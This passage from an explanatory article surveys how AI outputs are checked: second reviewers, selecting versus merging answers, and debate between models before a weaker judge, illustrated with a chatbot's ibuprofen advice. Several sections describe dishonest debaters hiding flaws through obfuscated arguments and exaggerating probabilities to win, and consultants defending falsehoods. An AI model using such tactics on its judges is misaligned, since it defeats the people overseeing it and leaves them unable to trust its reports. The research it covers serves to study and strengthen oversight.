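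How much the extra false rejections matter also depends on how many submissions are faulty. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a bug. At the corrected rates, a verdict-only review wrongly rejects about 3.3 of the 90 good programs, and an explain-and-fix review wrongly rejects about 5.3. The explain-and-fix review also gives the developer about nine working repairs, because 93.1% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests. Many developers would accept two more false rejections to get those repairs.

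They shouldn't apply the fixes automatically, though. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a program, the fix it proposed failed the tests or didn't run in 17.5% of cases, or 28.9% if programs later found to be defective are excluded.

### Checking the complaints

A second reviewer can look for false complaints as well as missed errors. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a critic reads a code change and another reviewer's comments on it, and must decide whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. For the ibuprofen reply, this critic could reject a complaint that the reply omits a warning when the warning is in the third paragraph. A critic that only looks for more faults would leave that complaint in place.

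However, giving agents an adversarial role doesn't guarantee that they will catch a false complaint. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to refute the others' findings, unanimously agreed that a reported security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was real. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist, providing evidence that none of the agents' arguments had contained.

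False complaints burden the people who receive them. The same paper reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, closed their reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Choosing one answer or merging several

When several models have produced different answers, a developer can choose one, take a vote or merge them. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared these methods on 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging, policy advice and fiction. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then a panel of three other models chose the best, the three original models voted, or Claude Sonnet merged the answers. Judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

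| Answers from | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | A panel chose one | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three different models | The writers voted | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Three different models | One model merged them | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Three copies of Opus | A panel chose one | 51.2% | 50.0% |

The original win rates favour the panel, because the same three judges chose the answer and then scored it. Judges that had not helped choose the answer gave smaller differences, but choosing still beat merging. Those figures come from only two judges, because a third scored almost every comparison as a tie.

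Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the results by how well the selector uses the differences between answers. Let M be the average quality of the answers, O the expected quality of the best one, and s the share of the gap between them that the selector captures. A random choice gives s = 0 and a perfect one gives s = 1. The chosen answer then has expected quality M + s(O − M). If a single strong model has quality μ, using the mixed team is better only when

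s > (μ − M)/(O − M).

Suppose the strong model scores 7, while the team's answers average 6 and the best of them averages 8. To beat the strong model, the selector has to capture more than half of the gap between 6 and 8. This requirement follows from the definition of s and doesn't predict which selectors will meet it.

The advantage of a mixed team is less certain than the advantage of choosing over merging. Opus may not have been the best single model on these tasks, so a single answer from GPT-5.4 or Gemini might also have beaten it. The independent judges also called every comparison for the three copies of Opus a tie, which is surprising for tasks such as writing fiction and may mean that they couldn't detect real differences. The merging result comes from only one round of merging by one model, and no people rated any of the answers.

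Merging may also work better for verdicts than for long answers. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini read four judges' verdicts and then either had to pick one or wrote its own. On the benchmark with human preference labels, its decision stayed the same when the responses were swapped 83.1% of the time if it picked a verdict and 85.4% if it wrote one.

Suppose two reviewers each list complaints about the ibuprofen reply. If one notices that it doesn't mention lisinopril and the other notices a wrong dose, keeping only the better list discards a real fault. A developer could instead combine the lists, remove repeats and check each complaint against the reply and the man's message.

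## Debate between two models before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a judge decides between them. Each debater has to defend its answer, whereas a reviewer of the ibuprofen reply can report any fault it notices, or none. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and may know much less than either debater. The debaters look for evidence and for each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points they still dispute.

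*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two models as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors.

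### A debate about one reply

Suppose the question is whether the man with back pain can safely follow the chatbot's reply. Model A argues that he can, and model B argues that he can't. The judge has read neither the man's message nor the reply, but both models can quote from them, and a program rejects false quotations.

| Step | Argument | Judge's view if the debate ended here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A points out that the reply recommends the labelled dose for five days, which is safe for most adults. | Safe |
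| 2 | B quotes the man's message, which mentions lisinopril, and explains that the combination can harm the kidneys. | Unsafe |
| 3 | A quotes the reply's advice to ask a pharmacist before starting. | Safe |
| 4 | B quotes the start of the same sentence, which limits that advice to people over 65, and the man's message, which gives his age as 48. | Unsafe |
| 5 | A has no answer and concedes. | Unsafe |

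The judge can decide by reading two short quotations. It doesn't need to check whether the reply describes the side effects correctly, because B never disputed that. But the result depends on B finding the age limit. A weaker opponent might have conceded after the third step, and the judge would have approved dangerous advice.

### From a right answer to a surviving case

A judge that grades the reply alone decides whether the advice is safe, but after a debate it decides which debater's case withstood the other's objections. Irving and colleagues expect these judgments to agree as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie, a condition they say experiments have to test in each setting.

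"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a debater should lose even with the best answer. Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska, even if Hawaii would be the best choice. If switching were allowed, a debater could keep changing its answer and never have to defend one.

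The judge's own beliefs can also decide a debate. A judge who is sure that anything sold without a prescription is harmless may reject B's warning despite the evidence. Debate also can't help if nobody can show the judge the decisive fact. Irving and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin flip.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and deliberately changed the judge's question. Their judges decided which of two answers was better, because it is often unclear whether a loosely worded claim counts as true.

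Barnes and Christiano also found that rewarding wins can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. One debater honestly says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the second debater wins 98% of the time. They instead recommend scoring each debater on the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerating debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one in 98% of cases but 5.3 points less in the other 2%, so it does worse on average.

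### One path through a tree of arguments

A complete case for or against the reply would include every argument, every answer to it, and every answer to that. If each statement could be any of ten, there are a million possible sequences of six statements. A debate follows only one of these paths, whereas splitting the judgment into a tree of sub-questions requires someone to answer every branch. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is still evidence about the whole tree if both debaters choose their best moves. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can guess which is stronger without being able to judge their moves.

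Complexity theory makes the argument precise. It classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that can quickly answer yes or no.

- Alone, the judge answers question q with H(q).
- With one adviser, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument x convinces the judge.
- With two debaters, the answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x convinces the judge whatever reply y the opponent makes.

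Longer debates have more alternating steps. If the number of steps can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

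Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose A claims there are 78,500. A must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and B points to it. A then splits that half the same way. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the halves add up at each step and whether that last number is prime.

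Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. In debates with six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though it had to beat all nine possible wrong digits for an image to count as a win. The figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Part of the improvement over random pixels probably comes from the honest debater choosing informative ones.

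### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, B has to know which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows which part is wrong. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factors by choosing a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor.

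If a judge rejects any argument that the opponent insists is flawed, even when the opponent can't locate the flaw, a dishonest debater could defeat a long, correct proof by insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly look fine.

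Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through the RSA example, because the proof that the test works looks so different from the claim about factors. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater would pick a sub-claim that was probably true if its answer was right and about 50% likely if its answer was wrong. It would argue for that sub-claim, then repeat this until it either was defending something true or had collected enough plausible false assumptions to support its answer.

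Honest arguments were also long. Two had 20 to 30 steps before they were half complete, so even slight doubts about each step would add up.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are either short enough for the debaters to search for a flaw or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. A debate about a 700-word reply would usually be short enough, but a 300-page safety analysis might be neither short nor robust.

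### Estimates in place of objections

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed debates that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which gives up the advantage of following a single path through the argument.

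Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but give the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
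4. The prover splits that sub-claim again, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, human judgment settles a claim small enough to check directly.

The prover gains points when it correctly says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the gain depends on the size of the error. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, whereas the opponent in an ordinary debate would have to name the false step. Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion, which needs all ten, a 0% chance. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and calls its estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero.

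Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator using only moderately more computation than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average gain low, even when the argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only under two conditions.

The prover must be able to answer every sub-claim that comes up. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, because any one error makes it fail and the errors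 might never coincide.

The protocol may reject a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol couldn't tell such an argument from a false one. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the way an earlier version defined stability.

An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so the estimator has to be very precise for honest and dishonest provers to receive clearly different rewards. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows with 8𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training might not find it.

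### Consultancy and the early experiments

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In many of these experiments, the experimenter assigns the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time when it defends a right answer and 60% when it defends a wrong one. If the consultant is assigned its answers and half of them are wrong, the judge is right in (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, of cases. If the consultant chooses its own answers and 90% of them are right, the same judge is right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. A debate that led to 70% accuracy would be more accurate than consultancy with assigned answers but less accurate than consultancy with chosen ones.

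The forced version is still a reasonable test if the worry is that a model might deceive its user, because it measures how well the judge resists a persuasive falsehood. But it makes consultancy look worse than it would be with a model that usually tries to be right.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker model judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not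 consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that debate's advantage over consultancy in these studies comes from settings where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Hiding the text from the judge also matters, because a debater who quotes the right passage is then supplying evidence rather than finding a flaw in something the judge has already seen.

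### A critic for judges of code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided both problems. A strong model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a problem and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons, so neither had to argue for an answer it believed was false. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

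The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Automatic checks determined which solutions were correct. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
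|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 80.5% | 87.9% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 91.7% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.7% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 81.9% | 83.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 76.4% | 77.6% | -0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two changes weren't. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% of all cases to 8.3%.

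Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection, not just summarise it. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judges checked less once a critic was involved. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts under consultancy but 31% under debate. One model produced these figures by reading the transcripts, and no human checked them. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

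In one case, the Qwen3.5-35B judge caught an error only with a critic's help. The problem asked for a tree of n connected points with a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected only sums below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge built a new test with three points and found the error itself.

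In the other case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the rebuttals added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. In theory, debaters gain by following a disagreement down to a small claim, but in this experiment one good objection was usually enough. In the larger Qwen pairing, judging a solution with only the critic's opening took about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with 38,000 for full consultancy, and macro-F1 was 0.846 instead of 0.692. Adding a second consultant to the Qwen pairings didn't close the gap, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

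Better judges gained less from having a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate's rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. This reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the original judge, a simpler judging prompt reduced the advantage to 7.3 points. With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was no longer significant.

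Errors in the answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In earlier trials on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to make judges accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposer's answer. Elasky and colleagues trace this to faulty tasks. One task was to return the dates in a range, including both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten, the judge agreed, and the benchmark counted the verdict as an error.

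### People and models with prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the more traditional form of debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, each defending one statement.

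One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement said that the United States had banned them and so restricted an existing market. The false one said that it had funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater with the true statement cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has never heard of Concorde can't tell from the exchange alone whether it carried passengers.

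Carro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs in two ways. They first asked participants what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept the numbers who were right and wrong roughly equal. They also had participants choose between the two specific statements before reading anything, to measure how many changed their minds in each direction.

Five experiments with 507 people in total gave these results:

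| What people read | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |

In the second row, 19 of 92 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, a net gain of 16 points. That group started with unusually few right answers. Across the three experiments that asked about the same statement before and after a debate, right answers rose from 157 to 190 out of 324 (48% to 59%), so ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than sixteen.

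The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the title suggests. Consultants defended the false statement as often as the true one, which favours debate for the reason given earlier. The gap between the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance. No group read a neutral summary of the facts, so some of the benefit may have come from learning about the topic rather than from hearing two sides.

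Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Confidence after a debate was a better indicator of accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

Discussion after the debate changed little. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of people and from 54.3% to 57.1% when one person talked with two models. Voting did better. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading it and 62.5% after. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These votes reuse the individual answers, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works.

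Model judges took part in more than 40 further experiments. In some, they gave their own views. In others, a prompt assigned a true belief about the topic to half of them and a false one to the other half.

| Judge | Own views: before → after | Assigned beliefs: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% (significant) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
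| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three of these five judges improved significantly in one of the two conditions, so the title's claim that weaker models don't correct their judgments is too broad. But the gains weren't reliable, and small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it gave its own views.

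The average for Claude Sonnet 4 also combines two opposite changes. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held a false one. The debate seems to have reinforced what the judges already believed. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. These results may not reflect real persuasion, though, because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

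Larger panels of model judges didn't help significantly, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy only for panels of seven judges that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree, which is probably an important difference from the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Its position was therefore evidence in itself. If a strong model examined a program and called it wrong, the judge had a reason for doubt before reading the details. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each statement, so the judge could learn only from the arguments and not from the disagreement itself.

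The judges also had different ways to check those arguments. A judge can trace a program by hand or compare the cells of a grid, but without access to Concorde's flight records, it has to rely on memory or on how convincing each side sounds.

The judges' prior knowledge also matters. People started near 50% accuracy on unfamiliar topics and could learn basic facts from the debate. Most models giving their own views started at 85% or more, so they had little room to improve and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Similarly, the improvement in judging code shrank when a stronger model was the judge.

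Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are stronger than the judge, but not by too much. That could explain why Gemma did badly, but not why GPT-5.2 benefited and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, since GPT-5.2 is the stronger of those two and so closer to the debaters in strength.

The studies also used different baselines. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improved on one-sided advocacy, and Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate improved on the judge's first answer. Under the original prompt, though, debate with the larger Qwen pairing improved on both, and the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.661 when it saw the solution with no arguments to 0.833 after a debate.

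For the ibuprofen reply, a developer would therefore do better to let the second model agree than to make it argue that the advice is dangerous. If the second model objects, it should point to something the judge can check, such as the age limit in the pharmacist advice. The judge should also see the man's message and the full reply, so that it can assess whether the advice is safe for him as well as which model argued better.
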